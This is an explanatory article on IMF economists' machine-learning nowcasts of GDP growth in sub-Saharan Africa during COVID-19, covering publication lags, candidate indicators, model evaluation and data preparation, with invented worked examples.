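# Machine learning for nowcasting economic activity in sub-Saharan Africa during the COVID-19 pandemic

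## Why GDP figures arrive late in sub-Saharan Africa and what nowcasting does about it

Official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value that all production in a country adds in a given period, usually take about three months to appear in sub-Saharan Africa, and more than a year in a few countries. Nowcasting means estimating a quantity, usually GDP growth, for the present or very recent past before the official figure appears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff built nowcasts of GDP growth for the region using machine learning, a family of statistical methods that search past data for patterns, mainly to predict new data well. Their models used data published within days or weeks, such as oil prices and business surveys.

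### How a quarterly GDP figure comes about

A statistical office can calculate GDP by adding up what each industry produces, minus the goods and services it uses up. It can also add up spending (household and government consumption, investment, and exports minus imports) or the incomes that production generates, chiefly wages and profits. The IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* covers data sources for all three approaches. They should give the same total, so statisticians can use one to check another. Kenya's statisticians now check spending estimates against production estimates, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the 2008 System of National Accounts* (2024).

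The most detailed sources are available at most once a year, so the quarterly figure relies on the annual one. The IMF advises compilers to start from the annual accounts and then look for sources that are also available every quarter, most commonly customs records of trade and the government's own accounts. For other industries, the statistics office picks a substitute series that should move with the output it wants to measure. Suppose the annual accounts put construction at 200 million shillings, and builders bought 400,000 tonnes of cement that year. Each tonne then represents 500 shillings of construction, so a quarter in which builders buy 110,000 tonnes is recorded as 55 million shillings. If builders switch to another material, cement sales fall while construction continues, so the IMF recommends reviewing every such series regularly.

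This takes time because the office can only start once customs, ministries and firms have sent in their data. Much of the region's economic activity is also missing from these data, because market traders, repairers and small farmers often keep no books and file no returns. Statisticians have to estimate this informal output from occasional household surveys and carry the estimate forward. When African statisticians discussed the next international accounting standard, Benin, Cameroon and the Central African Republic said they wanted to work on the informal sector. Kearns (2025), in *Forecasting the Present in Developing Economies*, also describes strained budgets and a shortage of skilled staff in low-income countries. The commission found that many African countries had base years (the years whose prices and industry structure anchor the accounts) more than five years old. Sudan was still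 using 1981/82 prices.

The first published figure is also provisional, because the office works from partial data, and the IMF tells compilers that they must revise it when fuller data come in. Larger changes follow when a country moves to a new base year and recalculates the size of whole industries. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics Among National and International Outlets* (2026) compares national offices' GDP figures for 2010 to 2024, in local currency, with those that the IMF, the World Bank and the UN publish. In about a third of the comparisons, the figures differed by at least 3 percent. Nigeria and Uganda were among nine countries where more than half did. Revisions explain only part of these gaps, and the gaps are in the level of GDP, which can change a good deal while growth changes little. Still, a researcher who fits a model to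 one version of a GDP series may later have to judge the model against another.

Most nowcasts for the region estimate year-on-year growth, the percentage change in inflation-adjusted GDP from the same quarter one year earlier. If GDP was 250 billion shillings in April to June 2019 and 240 billion in April to June 2020, year-on-year growth was −4 percent. Without comparing the same quarter of each year, an economy whose farmers sell most of their crop in one quarter would seem to boom and slump every year.

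### Who publishes, and how long it takes

In 2025, 34 percent of the world's economies published GDP only once a year, according to Akbal and Giannone (2026), in *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages*. Counts for Africa differ. In the UN commission's 2024 survey, 31 African countries reported that they compiled quarterly accounts "to varying degrees", up from 28 in 2022, and 26 of the 31 are in sub-Saharan Africa by the IMF's grouping. Akbal and Giannone list only 20 countries in the region with quarterly GDP and 17 with annual GDP alone. Burkina Faso, Burundi, Eswatini, the Gambia, Guinea and Zimbabwe are on the commission's list but also among those 17. The likeliest explanation is that these countries compile quarterly accounts but do not release them on a regular schedule. The Gambia, for example, released its first quarterly GDP figures in 2023, in one batch that reached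 back to 2013.

The median publication lag (the time between the end of a period and the release of the figure for it) was about 88 days for the 20 countries, compared with 30 days in the United States and 45 in Britain. Nigeria, at 56 days, and Angola, at 60, are close to Britain, but the lag is 93 days in Kenya, 162 in Ghana, 259 in Uganda and 289 in Togo. Akbal and Giannone also give 7 days for Cameroon and 4 for Lesotho, which are implausibly short, but leaving those two out barely changes the median.

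Countries that publish only annual GDP figures wait longer for data than their publication lags suggest. Mali releases its annual GDP 91 days after the year ends, so a slump that begins in January appears in the national accounts about 14 months after that month ends. Ethiopia's lag is 375 days, Eritrea's 522 and Liberia's 555.

### Estimating the present

Meteorologists coined the word "nowcasting" in the 1980s for predictions of the weather a few hours ahead. Kearns traces the economic version to 2002, when Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, asked Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin whether one large model could forecast the economy from many data series. They found that prediction worked only for the present, the very recent past and the very near future. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2008) turned that finding into a formal method. Statistical agencies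 release their series on different dates, so at any moment some series are more up to date than others, a pattern the three called a "jagged edge". Their method re-estimates current GDP growth after each release and measures how much that release changed the estimate.

An invented country shows the mechanics. Its statistical office publishes GDP 88 days after the quarter ends, so the figure for April to June 2020 is due on 26 September. A private firm also surveys company purchasing managers every month and publishes an index a few days after the month closes. A reading above 50 signals expansion. In past years, growth has averaged 4 percent when the index stood at 50 and has been 0.3 points lower for every point the index fell below that. An economist who applies this rule to the average of the months available so far gets these results:

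| Date in 2020 | New information | Average index for the quarter so far | Nowcast of year-on-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | April index: 30 | 30 | −2.0 percent |
| 3 June | May index: 36 | 33 | −1.1 percent |
| 3 July | June index: 45 | 37 | 0.1 percent |
| 26 September | Official GDP figure | – | −0.8 percent (outcome) |

The first estimate is available 144 days before the official figure. It is rough because it treats April as typical of the whole quarter, but it has the right sign. The estimate changes on 3 June only because the new reading was 36, while the rule implied another reading of 30. The six extra points raised the two-month average by three and the nowcast by 0.9. The last estimate misses the official figure by 0.9 points because the surveyed companies are only part of the economy. It is also further from the official figure than the June estimate was, which can happen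 in any single quarter even if more data help on average.

In practice, nowcasting systems combine many data series and weight them statistically. In *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya*, Danov, Giannone and colleagues (2026) update their estimate with every data release and separate the predictable part of each revision from the part that was news. According to a VoxDev summary of the Kenyan work, the nowcasts become more accurate as the official release approaches. The National Bank of Rwanda now includes nowcasts in the staff briefings before its quarterly monetary policy decisions.

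### What governments needed to know in spring 2020

When the first lockdowns began, a country with a lag of 88 days had official GDP figures only up to December 2019, before the virus reached the region. Finance ministries had to decide how much to spend and borrow, and central banks whether to cut interest rates, without knowing how far output and tax revenue had fallen. Oil exporters also faced a fall in the price of US crude, from about $60 a barrel before the pandemic to below $20 in April 2020.

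Governments had to respond to the pandemic before GDP figures were available. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Nowcast the GDP in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports that by mid-July 2020 governments in the region had planned extra spending and tax relief worth 2.6 percent of GDP on average. With 2025's publication lags, even Nigeria would not have published second-quarter GDP until late August. In Rwanda, officials from the finance ministry and central bank put together a weekly index of activity from exports, imports and the sales that shops' electronic billing machines sent to the tax authority. Kearns quotes one of the officials as saying that the index helped the government revise its growth projections.

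Those projections were badly out of date across the region. Before the pandemic, sub-Saharan Africa was expected to grow by 3.6 percent in 2020, but it shrank by 1.7 percent, according to the IMF's October 2021 estimate. Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Data Sparsity*, call that the worst contraction on record, and the second quarter was the low point. Choi and Iyer (2022), in *Real-Time Economic Indicators Help Better Track Activity in Africa*, cite the outbreak of war in Ukraine as another time when late GDP data made policy harder.

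Most of the evidence on how well machine learning filled this gap comes from three documents. Karim Barhoumi, Seung Mo Choi and five other IMF economists wrote the first, a draft dated 11 September 2020, which uses 11 countries that produce about three-quarters of the region's GDP to represent the whole. Their May 2022 paper extends the work into late 2021 and adds detailed results for Nigeria and Botswana. The IMF economist Reda Cherif and five co-authors, most of them from Harvard, wrote *Impact of COVID-19* (Buell, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They collected more than 300 data series for the region's nine largest economies, including mobile payments and web searches in local idiom, and built models for five of those economies. Their nowcasts cover the last quarter of 2019 and the first of 2020, so they stop just before the quarter in which the lockdowns did most of their damage.

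### Fitting a model and measuring its error

To nowcast GDP, a researcher fits a model to past quarters for which both GDP and the indicators are known. An indicator, or predictor, is any series that appears before GDP and helps to estimate it. A close fit to past quarters is little evidence that the model will predict new ones well. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard form of linear regression, chooses the weight on each indicator to minimize the sum of squared errors. With 36 quarters and 36 weights, it can match every quarter exactly, including the effects of a strike or a clerical mistake. This is called overfitting, and the model predicts new data worse because it has fitted the accidents of one sample.

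The remedy is to keep some quarters back. The researcher fits the model on a training set, say the first 36 of 40 quarters, and then has it predict the last four, the holdout set. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where n is the number of holdout quarters:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (prediction − outcome)² ]

Researchers also run simple benchmark models to judge a model's score by comparison. OLS is one benchmark. A random walk predicts that growth will equal last quarter's. An AR(1) model predicts growth from last quarter's growth alone, using a constant and a weight estimated from the training set. In the example below, the AR(1) prediction is 1.5 plus half of last quarter's growth, and growth in the quarter before the holdout set was 3 percent.

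| Holdout quarter | Outcome | New model | Random walk | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −6 | −1.5 |
| RMSE | | 2.1 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The new model's errors are −1, 1, 4 and 0. Their squares add up to 18, so the mean is 4.5 and its square root, the RMSE, is 2.1 percentage points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the third quarter alone accounts for 16 of the 18. The random walk misses the crash, then predicts another crash in the quarter of the rebound. Over the first two quarters alone, however, its RMSE is 0.7, against 1.0 for the new model. With so few quarters in the holdout set, the ranking of models can depend on whether the set includes a crisis.

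## Indicators that are published before GDP

Barhoumi and colleagues chose their indicators by whether they were historically related to GDP growth, were published well before the official GDP figure, and went back far enough, ideally as far as the GDP series.

Two Nigerian series illustrate the criteria of timeliness and correlation with growth. The world oil price is available almost in real time, and between 2011 and 2021 it rose and fell with growth in Nigeria, a large oil exporter. Nigeria's stock index is available just as quickly, but its year-on-year change showed no clear relation to growth, so it was considered less promising. A weakly correlated series may still be useful, because its relation to growth may not be linear. For example, halving the oil price might cut growth sharply while doubling it adds little, and a correlation coefficient would understate that link. Some machine-learning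 algorithms can fit such relations.

Indicators need to be chosen carefully because the samples are small. Ten years of quarterly GDP provides only about 40 observations, and adding a predictor with no clear relation to growth can make the nowcasts worse. For the region as a whole, Barhoumi and colleagues' 2020 draft used ten monthly series, covering the price of Brent crude oil; an index of industrial materials prices; business confidence and new vehicle sales in South Africa; PMIs (monthly surveys of purchasing managers) for South Africa, Nigeria and China; share prices; and exchange rates. For single countries, they add local series, such as diamond exports for Botswana. They also allow for a COVID-19 dummy, a variable equal to one in pandemic quarters and zero otherwise, to capture effects that the other indicators do not reflect.

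### A dataset of 322 series

Buell and colleagues collected far more series. Their data table lists 322, although the paper's introduction gives 350. The table includes 99 daily, 7 weekly, 185 monthly, 20 quarterly and 11 annual series. Kenya has 63 and South Africa 42, while Ethiopia, which had no quarterly GDP series, has only 6. The largest groups are 111 series on shipping, 36 on trade, 34 on Google searches and 25 on financial markets. Most came from commercial databases, central banks and IMF colleagues, but the team put together the search data itself.

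The first and last dates in the table show roughly how long each series is and how promptly it is published. The daily series run to April 2020, so a monthly series that ends in January was already months behind.

| Indicator | First entry | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Brent oil price | June 1993 | April 2020 |
| Exchange rates against the US dollar, nine countries | June 1993 (Nigeria: March 1994) | April 2020 |
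| Johannesburg share index | June 2006 | April 2020 |
| Daily ship traffic, ten countries | April 2015 | April 2020 |
| New vehicle sales, South Africa | January 1994 | March 2020 |
| PMIs for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | April 2017 | March 2020 |
| Tax revenue, Uganda | July 2012 | March 2020 |
| Card payments, Kenya | February 2009 | February 2020 |
| Mobile money, Kenya | March 2007 | January 2020 |
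| Exports and imports in US dollars, nine countries | August 1989 (South African imports: January 1998) | December 2019 |
| Google searches, Kenya | April 2005 | October 2019 |
| GDP, Kenya | First quarter of 2009 | Third quarter of 2019 |

A series can end early even when its publisher is fast. Google releases search data within days, so the October 2019 end date probably reflects when the team downloaded them. The dollar trade series, by contrast, were only one quarter ahead of Kenya's GDP. Few of the series are published quickly and also have a long history, and most of those come from financial and commodity markets.

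### Market prices and business surveys

Commodity prices are available daily and go back decades. Besides Brent, Buell and colleagues' dataset includes cocoa and coffee prices from 2006 and gold prices from 2017. Barhoumi and colleagues use an industrial materials index, which reflects demand from factories around the world. It tends to move with the oil price, so it may add little to a model that already includes oil.

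Higher oil prices raise export income in Nigeria and Angola but make fuel more expensive for importers, whose growth may slow. Prices also don't measure how much a country produces. Year-on-year GDP growth is adjusted for price changes, so cheaper oil lowers it only when producers pump less, or when the government and households cut spending as their income falls. Data on oil output would help, but they are published later than prices. In their September 2020 draft, Barhoumi and colleagues had output for Nigeria and Angola up to June, and for the region's smaller producers only up to March.

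PMIs also appear quickly, and they come directly from companies. Nigeria's fell to about 37 in April 2020 and was back at 50 in July. Purchasing managers compare each month with the one before, so the July reading meant that conditions had stopped getting worse, not that business had returned to its 2019 level. Anyone nowcasting year-on-year growth has to allow for this monthly comparison. For South Africa, the draft gives an April 2020 reading of about 18, after a 30 percent drop from a year earlier. These figures are hard to reconcile because they imply a reading of about 26 in April 2019, well before the pandemic.

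The PMI series in Buell and colleagues' dataset are also short. Those for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa cover only 12 quarters and miss both an earlier recession in Nigeria and the commodity price fall of 2015–16. South Africa's business confidence survey goes back to 1975, but it is quarterly. All these surveys mainly cover established companies, so they reveal little about market traders and small farmers.

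Exchange rates are available as quickly as commodity prices. Barhoumi and colleagues use the real effective exchange rate, which averages a currency's value against those of the country's trading partners and adjusts for differences in inflation. Currencies often weaken when export income falls or investors withdraw money, and many of the region's currencies weakened in 2020. The exchange rate is less informative where the government fixes it. Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire use currencies pegged to the euro, so their exchange rates against the dollar mostly follow the euro.

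Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn. The available data go back further in some countries than in others. In Buell and colleagues' dataset, the stock indexes for Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda begin only in April 2016, but the share prices of large banks there go back to 2006 or 2009. Share prices can mislead because few African companies are listed on a stock market, and those that are listed are often banks or other large firms. Foreign investors may also sell African shares because of events elsewhere.

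### Trade, vehicle sales and government records

Trade data are closely tied to GDP because statisticians use the same customs records to compile both. They are often published late, as the table shows, although Kenya's central bank had its own trade figures up to February 2020. Trading partners' records can fill some of the gap. Barhoumi and colleagues nowcast Nigeria's GDP using its imports from the United States and India, and they take the Indian part from India's figures for exports to Nigeria. Dollar values can mislead because they change with prices as well as quantities. Buell and colleagues' dataset for Uganda has the advantage of including the volume of coffee, maize, cotton and sugar exports since July 2012. Customs records also omit much of the informal small-scale trade across land borders.

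New vehicle sales show how willing households and firms are to make large purchases. South Africa's motor industry association publishes them monthly, and the series goes back to 1994. Sales in March 2020 were more than 30 percent lower than a year earlier, although the national lockdown began only in the last days of the month. Buyers can easily postpone buying a new car, so sales fluctuate far more than GDP. They also reflect the choices of better-off households and larger firms, which makes them a better indicator for South Africa than for poorer countries.

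Governments collect some taxes every month, so tax revenue can show a downturn in sales, wages and imports early. Uganda's series was one month behind in April 2020. In June 2020, revenue was almost 40 percent below its June 2019 level in South Africa but close to it in Uganda. Revenue is only an indirect measure of output, because it also falls when governments cut rates or let firms pay later, as many did during the pandemic, and it hardly changes when informal businesses that pay little tax lose customers.

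Electricity generation reflects activity in mines, factories, offices and homes that have a connection. Barhoumi and colleagues include it for Botswana, in a dataset that starts in the second quarter of 2008. Generation is a weaker measure where many farms and households have no connection. It also falls when a power station breaks down, even if the country imports electricity to make up the difference. Buell and colleagues include a series on Uganda's electricity exports but none on generation.

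Tourist arrivals are useful for countries that depend on visitors, such as Cabo Verde, Mauritius and Seychelles. Border officials count arrivals as they happen, but some countries publish the totals sooner than others. Google searches can give an earlier signal. For Botswana, the IMF team uses searches for the country's name in the travel category, which the IMF describes as an indicator of future visits. Arrival numbers don't measure spending, and they are much less useful when borders close, because they stay near zero whether the rest of the economy is shrinking or recovering.

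### Mobile money, cards and web searches

Mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone without a bank account. Kenya's central bank has published monthly figures since March 2007, and Buell and colleagues include 12 mobile money series. Four give the number of agents (the shops where customers pay in and take out cash), the number of accounts, the number of transactions and their total value. The other eight are growth rates and ratios calculated from those four, such as the average size of a transaction. Another 12 series give the number and value of card payments by type, including debit, credit and prepaid cards. The team found monthly payments data only for Kenya and suggests that other countries may publish them quarterly.

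Payments data are attractive for the region because market traders and other informal businesses use mobile money, so the data cover some activity that tax records and company surveys omit. The main difficulty is that mobile payments also rise when people switch from cash to phones, even if sales don't grow. If a trader's sales fall by a tenth but the share paid by phone doubles, the trader's mobile payments rise by 80 percent. This problem was greatest at the start of the series, when the service was new and accounts were growing fast.

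Google Trends, a free service, shows how often people search for a word compared with other periods. Buell and colleagues expected people to search more for words related to jobs, money and phone credit when times were hard. They asked native speakers for local terms, including "pesa" (Swahili for money), "kudi" (Hausa) and "sente" (Luganda). Not all of them produced usable data. The final table has "kudi" for Ghana and "sente" for Uganda, but not "pesa". For Kenya it has "cheddar", "dough" and the name of the phone company MTN. The team found no suitable local phrases for Angola and too few searches for its Amharic words in Ethiopia. The search series start between 2005 (Kenya and South Africa) and 2013 (Côte d'Ivoire).

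Search data have several weaknesses:

- Only people with internet access appear in them, and as access spreads, the kind of person who searches changes.
- The figures are relative to the highest point in the series, so they do not show how many people searched.
- Some terms have other meanings. People search for "dough" when they want to bake, and "737", which the team uses for a Nigerian bank's payment service, is also a Boeing aircraft.
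- The direction of the effect is uncertain. More searches for "job" could come from people who have lost work or from people who have heard that firms are hiring.

Google's pandemic mobility reports, which track visits to workplaces and other places, have a further problem: they begin only in early 2020.

### Indicators from other countries

Several of the series above come from outside the country whose GDP is being nowcast. Barhoumi and colleagues use them because a downturn in one country can spread to its neighbors and trading partners, and because a single cause, such as a fall in world commodity prices, can affect many countries at once. South Africa's share prices may therefore help nowcast GDP in a country with few financial links to South Africa, because they reflect investors' willingness to take risks in the region as a whole.

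Foreign data are also often published sooner. Botswana sells many of its diamonds to the United States and India, so the team's Botswana model includes both countries' GDP. The US figure for the second quarter of 2020 came out well before Botswana's, which appeared in September.

For some African countries, a model fitted to the roughly ten years of data available to the IMF team would associate a higher euro area PMI with slower growth. The relationship should be the opposite, because Europe buys African exports, but the two regions had their worst periods at different times. The euro area's PMI was low around 2012, during its debt crisis, when African economies were not in a similar slump. Sub-Saharan Africa's big shock was the fall in commodity prices in 2015–16, after the euro area's crisis had passed.

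Suppose, using invented figures, that the European PMI averaged 46 in 2012, when an African country's economy grew by 6 percent, and 53 in 2016, when it grew by 2.5 percent. A model that fits a straight line to these two years predicts half a percentage point less growth for every extra point on the PMI. If the PMI then rises by 10 points as Europe recovers from the pandemic, the model lowers its estimate of the country's growth by 5 percentage points, just as exports to Europe are picking up.

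This is why the team does not choose predictors on statistical grounds alone. The link in the data between the European PMI and African growth reflects the timing of two crises, and 40 quarters do not include enough other crises to correct it. An economist who knows the history can see that the sign is wrong and leave the series out. The same risk applies to indicators whose sign looks right, but it is harder to notice.

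### Ships and nitrogen dioxide

Large ships regularly broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions. IMF economists used these signals to estimate the cargo entering and leaving each country's ports. The 2020 draft by Barhoumi and colleagues shows that seaborne exports from sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 20 percent year-on-year before recovering strongly from early May. Imports were still almost 10 percent down in late July. The draft is dated 11 September, so Barhoumi and colleagues had these numbers within weeks, but they did not use them in their model.

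The dataset of Buell and colleagues has ten shipping series for each of ten coastal countries, covering the number of ships, their capacity and their estimated load. These 100 series make up almost a third of the dataset, but they begin in 2015, so they cover only about 20 quarters. Some are in the paper's factor models, but none are in its machine-learning models. Ship data measure weight, so iron ore counts for far more than gold of the same value. They do not directly cover Ethiopia and Uganda, which are landlocked. Some of the cargo arriving in Kenya is bound for Uganda, so Kenya's figures partly reflect Ugandan demand.

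Vehicles, power stations and factories release nitrogen dioxide when they burn fuel. Satellites can measure this gas, which allows comparisons between countries that publish few statistics. The 2020 draft presents monthly data from the US space agency NASA, averaged over 45 countries in the region, and shows a marked fall during the pandemic. The average gives every country the same weight, so Lesotho counts as much as Nigeria. Clouds can hide the gas from the satellite, and farmers and herders also release it when they burn fields and grassland. Nitrogen dioxide, like the ship data, is not one of the ten predictors. Buell and colleagues have no satellite data on air pollution, only air quality indexes for Ethiopia and Uganda that start in 2016 and 2017.

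### Night-time lights

Researchers have studied night-time lights more than any other satellite measure of the economy. Shops, factories, roads and homes use more light as incomes rise, and satellites record it everywhere, including in countries with weak statistics. The IMF lists night-time lights among the non-traditional inputs for nowcasting. The two main sources are DMSP, an older group of US military satellites, and VIIRS, a newer instrument. DMSP provides yearly images from 1992 to 2013, while VIIRS has provided monthly images since 2012, with 45 times the spatial resolution.

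The two sets of night-light data are hard to join. The older sensor had a maximum reading, so a busy city center and a much brighter one could look the same, and city light often appeared to spread into the dark countryside. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected for these faults and for the change of satellite to make one comparable yearly series from 1992 to 2023. In the low-income settings they examined, the corrected series predicted local development better than the raw data, especially changes over time. It would not help with a nowcast because it is annual and the August 2025 version stopped at 2023. Early estimates have to use the monthly images, and clouds leave few clear nights in the rainy season.

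Light and GDP have different units, so economists convert between them using an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1 percent change in light. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10 percent more light corresponds to about 5 percent more GDP. According to the World Bank, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil pioneered the yearly estimate in 2012, using the older satellites. In *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022) estimated a quarterly elasticity using VIIRS data from many countries. They knew of no widely accepted quarterly elasticity before theirs. When they applied it to the pandemic, they found larger falls in activity in richer and more densely populated regions.

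Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, compared VIIRS night lights with official local GDP in Kenya's 47 counties up to 2019. They left out groups of counties, fitted a model to the rest, and predicted GDP per square kilometer in those left out. A model using only the year and each county's area explained 84.6 percent of the variation. Adding lights raised that to 95.1 percent, which removed about two-thirds of the remaining error variance, but predictions were still typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Area predicts GDP per square kilometer so well in Kenya because the largest counties are mostly dry and thinly populated. In US counties, the model without lights explained only 18.8 percent of the variation, and adding lights raised that to 88.6 percent.

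Kenya's elasticity was well below one, while those of Italy and the United States were close to one. Fiaschi and colleagues trace part of such differences to the way researchers use the data. Economic activity produces light, but a researcher predicts activity from light, and any light that has nothing to do with activity weakens the estimated link. For the smallest areas they show that

estimated elasticity ≈ true elasticity × V / (V + N)

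where V is the variance of activity across places (in logarithms) and N is the variance of the unrelated part of the light signal. If the true elasticity is 1 and N is a quarter of V, the estimate is 0.8. Adding small areas together averages out the noise but has a second effect, which pulls the estimate toward one. In Indonesia, the elasticity was higher for provinces than for the districts inside them. A conversion rate from one country, or from large regions, may therefore be wrong for another country or for smaller areas.

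A version of their formula that assumes no noise has no valid solution for Kenya. They conclude that the noise must be substantial because much farming and informal work produces little light. A given amount of light corresponds to far more GDP in Kenya than in the United States or Italy. The errors were largest in the darkest places.

Farming causes the same problem across the region. *Shedding light on development* (Jhamb, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched lights to household surveys from 34 sub-Saharan countries between 2004 and 2019. The surveys cover 39,072 local groups of households, each scored on possessions such as phones, radios and cars. On data the model had not used, lights explained 43 percent of the variation in wealth in urban areas and 21 percent in rural areas, after allowing for differences between countries and years. At least half of the rural groups were in places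 with no measurable light, so a good or failed harvest there would not change the satellite reading.

Jhamb and colleagues also compared lights with estimates of local GDP per person up to 2015 and found an elasticity of 0.035. A place with 10 percent more light than another would have about 0.35 percent more GDP per person. The paper's text misstates this as 3.4 percent more for a 1 percent difference in light. The elasticity is low partly because the GDP estimates vary little within each country. Differences between countries explain 91 percent of the variation before lights are added to the model.

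Most of these tests examine whether brighter places are richer, but nowcasting depends on whether a country's lights change when its GDP growth changes from one quarter to the next. Lights and GDP do not always change together. A new power line can brighten a poor district without making it much richer, and a lockdown can close offices while the streetlights stay on. The Kenyan and 34-country studies measure levels and stop before the pandemic, and the quarterly work by Beyer and colleagues uses a global sample. According to *Using Nighttime Luminosity as a Proxy for Economic Growth in Africa*, researchers can use lights to estimate growth within a country only if the link holds for the country as a whole.

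Neither IMF project used night-time lights during the pandemic. Barhoumi and colleagues did not include them in their Nigerian, Botswanan or regional models, and none of the 322 series that Buell and colleagues collected measures them.

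## Preparing short, incomplete and mixed-frequency data

Most models need their data in one table, with a row for each quarter, a column for each predictor and no empty cells. Data for sub-Saharan Africa rarely fit this form, for five reasons.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Few quarters of GDP | Ten years of quarterly figures give about 40 rows |
| Indicators with short histories | Ship traffic data begin in 2015 |
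| Missing values | Clouds hide a month of night-time lights |
| Different frequencies | Exchange rates are daily, vehicle sales monthly and GDP quarterly |
| No quarterly GDP at all | Ethiopia and Sierra Leone |

Solving one data problem can make another worse. Starting the sample later allows more predictors but leaves fewer observations, and splitting a monthly series into quarterly ones adds predictors without adding observations.

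### More predictors than quarters

Over half of all countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, according to *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025). Buell and colleagues had far fewer for their machine-learning models, and they had more predictors than observations in every country they studied.

| Country | Period | Predictors | Observations | Quarters in the training set |
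|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2007–2019 | 74 | 51 | 41 |
| Kenya | 2011–2019 | 142 | 35 | 26 |
| Nigeria | 2011–2019 | 51 | 35 | 28 |

There are more predictors than data series because each monthly series fills three columns and each daily series fills six. Nigeria's 51 predictors appear to come from ten monthly series, three daily series, two quarterly series and the previous quarter's GDP growth.

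Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when predictors outnumber observations. An invented example with three indicators and two quarters shows why:

| | Indicator A | Indicator B | Indicator C | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Quarter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New quarter | 0 | 1 | −1 | ? |

Weights of 2 on A, 2 on B and 0 on C match both past quarters exactly. So do weights of 0, 0 and 2. For the new quarter, however, the first set predicts growth of 2 percent and the other predicts −2 percent, and nothing in the data favors either. The general formula for the OLS weights is

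β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X is the table of predictors, with n rows and p columns, and y is the column of GDP growth rates. XᵀX has p rows and p columns but contains at most n independent equations. If p is larger than n, it has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the past equally well. Kenya's model would have 35 equations for 142 unknown weights.

Penalized regression gets around this problem by penalizing large weights, and factor models such as the three-pass regression filter do so by condensing many indicators into one or a few series. Buell and colleagues fitted their OLS benchmark to only ten monthly series, taken from the IMF's early regional model, so differences between its results and those of their other models reflect the data as well as the method.

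Richer countries have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020) describe a model of US growth that uses four quarters of data on 35 monthly indicators and so has 420 weights (3 months × 4 quarters × 35 indicators). The United States has fewer than 300 quarterly growth figures since the Second World War.

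### Choosing a start date

Buell and colleagues' machine-learning models need every predictor to cover the same period, so the shortest series sets the start date. South Africa's inventory data go back to 1960, but its shipping data go back only to 2015. A model that includes shipping can use at most 20 quarters up to the end of 2019, while a model without it can use many more. For each country, the team chose a start date that kept most predictors and left what they judged to be enough quarters.

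This choice also determines which crises the model covers. South Africa's sample starts in 2007 and includes the recession of 2008–09, but the samples for Kenya and Nigeria start in 2011 and miss it. The team's separate factor model for Kenya, which includes ship traffic, starts in 2015 and has only six indicators.

Adding older data does not always improve a model. Uganda's GDP series began in 2008, but the team left out 2008–10 because growth was much more volatile then than later, and ordinary least squares (OLS) assumes that the size of the errors stays about the same over time. Leaving those years out made the sample smaller, with fewer examples of the sharp swings needed for nowcasting 2020.

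A useful indicator can have too short a history for nowcasting. Google's mobility reports start in early 2020, so their column would be empty in a training set that runs from 2011 to 2019. The reports also compare visits with a period just before the pandemic, so year-on-year changes could not be calculated until 2021. Barhoumi and colleagues used the reports to describe the crisis but not to nowcast GDP. They left the use of such short series to future research on algorithms that handle missing data better.

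### Converting series to year-on-year growth

Buell and colleagues convert GDP, trade, vehicle sales and many other amounts to percentage changes from a year earlier. This removes seasonal swings and puts series measured in cars, dollars and shillings on a similar scale. They leave inflation and business surveys as they are.

Growth rates cannot fall below −100 percent but can rise above 100 percent, so the conversion does not keep values between −1 and 1, as the team expected. Suppose a country's dealers sold 5,000 cars in April 2019, 500 in April 2020 and 4,500 in April 2021. Year-on-year growth would be −90 percent in 2020 and 800 percent in 2021, although sales in 2021 were still a tenth below their 2019 level. A linear model with a fixed weight on car sales would then predict a very large boom.

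Logarithms reduce the problem. The factor models use the log change,

100 × ln(this month ÷ same month last year)

which gives −230 for the fall and 220 for the rise. For small changes the two measures are almost the same: 3 percent growth becomes 2.96.

Converting a series to year-on-year growth removes its first year of data. Kenya's quarterly GDP series begins in 2009, so its growth series begins in 2010. Each past growth rate that the model uses as a predictor removes another quarter.

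The team's list of converted series does not include exchange rates or share prices. If a currency loses value almost every year, its exchange rate in levels mostly measures the passage of time. A model may then link a weak currency to whatever growth rate occurred in the last years of the sample.

### Skip-sampling

Skip-sampling turns one monthly series into three quarterly ones, one for each month of the quarter. Buell and colleagues average daily and weekly data over two weeks to smooth out noise, then split the averages in the same way.

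In an invented example, one US dollar costs 104, 105, 105, 106, 105, 106, 107, 107, 108 and 107 shillings on the first ten trading days of April. The average, 106, becomes the first exchange rate entry for the second quarter. Each entry covers two weeks except the last, which covers three because a quarter has 13 weeks.

| Predictor | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sales, first month (year-on-year, percent) | −2 | −60 |
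| Vehicle sales, second month | 1 | −35 |
| Vehicle sales, third month | −10 | −15 |
| Exchange rate, weeks 1–2 (shillings per dollar) | 100 | 106 |
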